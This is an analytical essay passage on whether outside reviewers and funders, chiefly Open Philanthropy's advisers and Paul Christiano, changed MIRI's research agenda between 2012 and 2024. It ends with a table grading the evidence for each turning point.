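If MIRI had been following its critics, its research should have become more like the research they recommended. Its methods did change this way in one respect. An adviser had expected that a system reasoning with probabilities could trust itself without running into trouble from Gödel's theorem. In 2017, MIRI reported that its work on decision theory now used probability in places where it had once used formal proof. The reason it gave was that probabilistic methods had produced most of its own recent progress on reflective reasoning. MIRI was already developing logical induction when the advisers wrote their reviews, so it probably didn't need them to suggest this change.

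MIRI's choice of topics is harder to reconcile with the reviews. The external reviewers were most impressed by the HOL paper, on reflective reasoning, but in August 2016 MIRI made that topic a lower priority for the year and planned for six people to concentrate on logical uncertainty, decision theory and naturalized induction. The only reason it gave was that it was less confident of finding more easy results on reflective reasoning until it made progress on logical uncertainty or decision theory. It could also have been agreeing with the advisers, who had doubted that the HOL paper was relevant to practical AI, but they had doubts about logical uncertainty too, and MIRI kept working on that.

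MIRI then let the machine learning agenda lapse, although this was the part of its research closest to the advisers' own work. Open Philanthropy had said that impressive results from that agenda could justify renewing the grant. The goal of the 2017 programme was to replace the standard method of training neural networks, and no reviewer had suggested this.

When a reviewer complained that MIRI's researchers had no real computer science sensibilities, Soares treated this as a description of what made MIRI useful. He said MIRI deliberately chose questions that were a poor fit for established methods, because it expected to add more there than where many others were already working. He thought its most interesting results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". One example was Andrew Critch's result on cooperation between programs, which used Löb's theorem, an unusual tool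 in game theory.

When the 2017 programme failed, MIRI did not turn to the alternatives its critics preferred. It said it was still pessimistic about most other people's proposals, and that its next directions would probably not resemble those popular elsewhere. In 2022 Bensinger said that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as that the first decisive AI systems would be safe by default. He thought their research therefore couldn't help in the situation MIRI considered most likely.

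By 2024, MIRI's leaders agreed with the advisers that its theoretical research was a poor bet if powerful AI came soon. But the advisers had thought other technical research was more promising, while MIRI's leaders had lost hope in almost all technical research.

### What the participants have said

Soares gave the most direct acknowledgement of influence when he announced the 2016 grant. He said that "challenging and deep conversations" with researchers at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy over the years had helped MIRI refine its views and arguments. The conversations were about MIRI's strategy, so they may well have affected its decisions. But MIRI could have refined its arguments without changing its conclusions, and in the same announcement it defended the two papers that the reviewers had liked least.

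There is better evidence that MIRI influenced Open Philanthropy than that the reviews influenced MIRI. Open Philanthropy said that its informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate the risks of advanced AI, which it later made a focus area. Karnofsky also listed in detail the people, events and arguments that had changed his mind since 2012. Nobody at MIRI seems to have written a comparable account of how the reviews affected them.

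Yudkowsky's later comments on Open Philanthropy make it unlikely that its general verdict persuaded him. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that it had bad estimates of when AI would arrive and how likely disaster was. He believed that it had reached these estimates through bad reasoning and that they had controlled funding, but he asked readers to correct him if he had the history wrong. The post also wasn't about HRAD, and he could have accepted a technical point from people he disagreed with about timelines.

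He may have lost much of his hope before the review began. A commenter under *What just happened?* quoted him as saying in an interview, "I did my crying in 2015", and took this to mean that he had by then stopped expecting alignment to be solved in time, presumably because of the founding of OpenAI. This is second-hand and partly guesswork, but it fits the view that events in AI affected him more than reviews did.

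Christiano was probably the critic best placed to change MIRI's mind, since he had worked on its problems himself. In the exchange Bensinger quoted in 2017, Christiano wanted people to try the easy approaches to alignment thoroughly before trying a very hard one. He thought MIRI believed it had basically ruled out the easy approaches, for complicated and subtle reasons. Bensinger corrected him on Soares's behalf, saying that the two men, who had been in contact for years, disagreed about which approaches looked easy. Soares thought an ordinary game theorist would find MIRI's framework, which is built around goals and utility functions, much less strange than Christiano's chain of AI systems that each train a more capable successor.

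In late 2021, MIRI published a series of long conversations between its researchers and people who disagreed with them, including Christiano and Richard Ngo. They argued mainly about how difficult alignment is and how suddenly AI will improve. Soares had given up on the 2017 directions a year earlier, so the conversations can't explain that decision.

Taylor is an important witness because she led the machine learning agenda, but the relevant evidence is second-hand. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Wei Dai recalled hearing from her, some time after 2016, that MIRI was recruiting for a major effort to reach AGI. If he remembered correctly, MIRI had ambitious plans of its own around the time it began the 2017 programme. Garrabrant was the main author on both logical uncertainty papers, but does not appear to have said publicly whether the reviews affected his work.

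Outsiders seem to have influenced the agenda's name. Bensinger recalled that MIRI began to call it "agent foundations" partly because some people thought the name described the research better. He thought one of them was Stuart Russell.

### Money and the wider field

Open Philanthropy's grants gave MIRI little financial reason to change its research. Open Philanthropy doubted the agent foundations agenda in 2016, but it increased its funding in 2017, largely because of logical induction, a product of that agenda. If MIRI had wanted to please this funder, it would have had good reason to continue the same work, but it had announced its exploratory research six months before the larger grant.

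A shortage of money clearly didn't force MIRI to retreat from its 2017 programme. MIRI called 2017 its best year so far for fundraising, thanks to cryptocurrency donors as well as Open Philanthropy, and its fundraiser that December brought in about $2.5 million from 358 donors. It later announced the programme's failure in the same year that it received its largest grant. It chose not to hold a fundraiser that winter, partly because it wanted firmer plans before asking donors for more.

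Money may have had more effect on when MIRI acted. In 2015, MIRI had said that it might run several programmes when it could support a larger team, so the smaller grant in 2016 could have delayed this a little.

People still disagree about what a larger grant would have funded. In a comment on Ngo's essay, Dai argued that it would have funded a small team's attempt to build a self-improving, aligned AI. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still planned this in 2016, and added that the plan's first step was to solve agent foundations, so it would have failed without doing much harm. Dai cited a plan from about 2013, the lack of any clear retraction and what Taylor had told him. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards AI that carries out limited tasks, though he didn't think this affected his point much. His evidence doesn't establish what MIRI would have done with the money.

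The advisers may have influenced MIRI more through their own research than through their reviews. Christiano helped develop the method of training from human feedback used in ChatGPT, and MIRI named the models behind ChatGPT among its reasons for turning to policy. But Christiano would presumably have done that research even if he had never reviewed MIRI's work, so this influence didn't come from his criticism.

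### What outsiders could not see

Outsiders had no access to most of the 2017 programme, so they couldn't find mistakes in its theory or dispute its experiments. Specific technical criticism can therefore have done little to end it, unless it came from someone MIRI had told about the work in confidence. General doubts could still have had some effect, since anyone could argue that a small nonprofit was unlikely to find a replacement for gradient descent.

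The review doesn't seem to have caused the secrecy either. MIRI said it was mainly worried about speeding up AI, and it didn't list bad reviews among its reasons. It also continued to publish theory that anyone could criticise, including *Embedded Agency*, which suggests it wasn't trying to avoid more bad reviews.

Privacy also makes it harder to show that criticism had no influence. In 2016, Open Philanthropy expected to take up much more of MIRI's staff time, partly to share and address its concerns about what MIRI was doing. In April 2017, MIRI named Open Philanthropy as one of the groups it most wanted to exchange views with on the assumptions behind its research. Such conversations could have changed someone's mind without leaving a public record.

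### The write-ups that both sides promised

In 2016, MIRI and Open Philanthropy both intended to explain their disagreement in more detail. That October, Bensinger told Gregory Lewis that neither had yet found time, and suggested that Lewis ask him again once they had. He hoped the write-ups would help other people judge MIRI's research on its merits. The two organisations followed through on only some of these plans.

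| Promise | What appeared |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2016: the details of its assessment, to be added to its account of the grant | The account still gives only the main conclusions. Dewey published his own reasons separately in 2017. |
| Soares, 2016: a series of blog posts about his two main disagreements with the advisers | No such series seems to have appeared. |
| Soares, 2016: posts on why MIRI studied systems that reason about themselves | *Embedded Agency* covers the subject, but not as a reply to the reviews. |
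| MIRI, 2017: articles on four topics, including guidelines for AGI projects and why developers need to understand how an AI system reasons | Partly delivered. MIRI argued for deeper understanding in 2018, and a draft by Yudkowsky on what an AGI project needs came out in 2022. |
| Soares, July 2017: a hope that MIRI and Open Philanthropy would publish part of their continuing discussions | No sign of publication. |

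Some of the delays had ordinary causes. Yudkowsky wrote his draft in 2017, and MIRI's staff wanted for years to release it but never managed a revision they were happy with. They finally published it almost unedited. MIRI also said in 2017 that writing up results took researchers' time, though it thought this was usually worth it.

In late 2017, MIRI published an outline of its strategy, reasoning backwards from a good long-term future. MIRI argued that humanity would first need a stable period in which to make careful decisions, which would require someone to end the immediate danger from AI. It thought a careful project would most likely do this with an AI system limited to a few specific tasks. The developers would have to understand how every part of the system worked, so MIRI wanted its research to steer the field towards designs people could understand.

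This explains why Soares cared so much about changing which kind of AI came first, but it doesn't answer the advisers' doubt that MIRI's theory could do so. The most important missing source is the series Soares planned to base on notes from his conversations during the review. It would have covered the two beliefs he thought explained most of the disagreement. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the advisers changed his mind about either belief.

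### The evidence for each turning point

Evidence that MIRI acted on outside criticism counts as strong here if someone involved credits the criticism and both the timing and the content of the change fit it. The evidence is weak if the timing or the content suggests that criticism played a part, but another explanation works at least as well. It is absent if the only link is that the criticism came before the change.

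| Turning point | Evidence of uptake | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013: from outreach to research | Weak | The change fits one of Karnofsky's complaints, but Muehlhauser said he had begun work on many of them before Karnofsky published. |
| May 2016: machine learning agenda | Weak | MIRI discussed it with all four advisers, but progress in deep learning is enough to explain it. |
| 2017: machine learning agenda lapses | Absent | MIRI moved away from the kind of research its critics preferred. |
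| 2017: new research directions | Weak | Hiring engineers fits a complaint about practical experience, but the ideas came from inside MIRI and partly predate the review. |
| 2017–2018: research becomes private | Absent | Open Philanthropy had wanted MIRI's case to be easier to evaluate, and this made it harder. |
| December 2020: 2017 directions judged a failure | Absent | MIRI cited slow progress, and few outsiders knew enough about the work to criticise it in detail. |
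| 2023: policy and communications come first | Absent | MIRI cited progress in AI, lost hope in technical solutions and a receptive public. |
| June 2024: agent foundations team leaves | Weak | MIRI came to share the advisers' doubt that the theory would help in time, but only after eight years and a large change in its own forecasts. |

The grades for May 2016 and early 2017 are the least certain, because MIRI was talking a lot with the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff in that period. These grades could be higher if Soares's notes showed that one of those conversations changed his plans.
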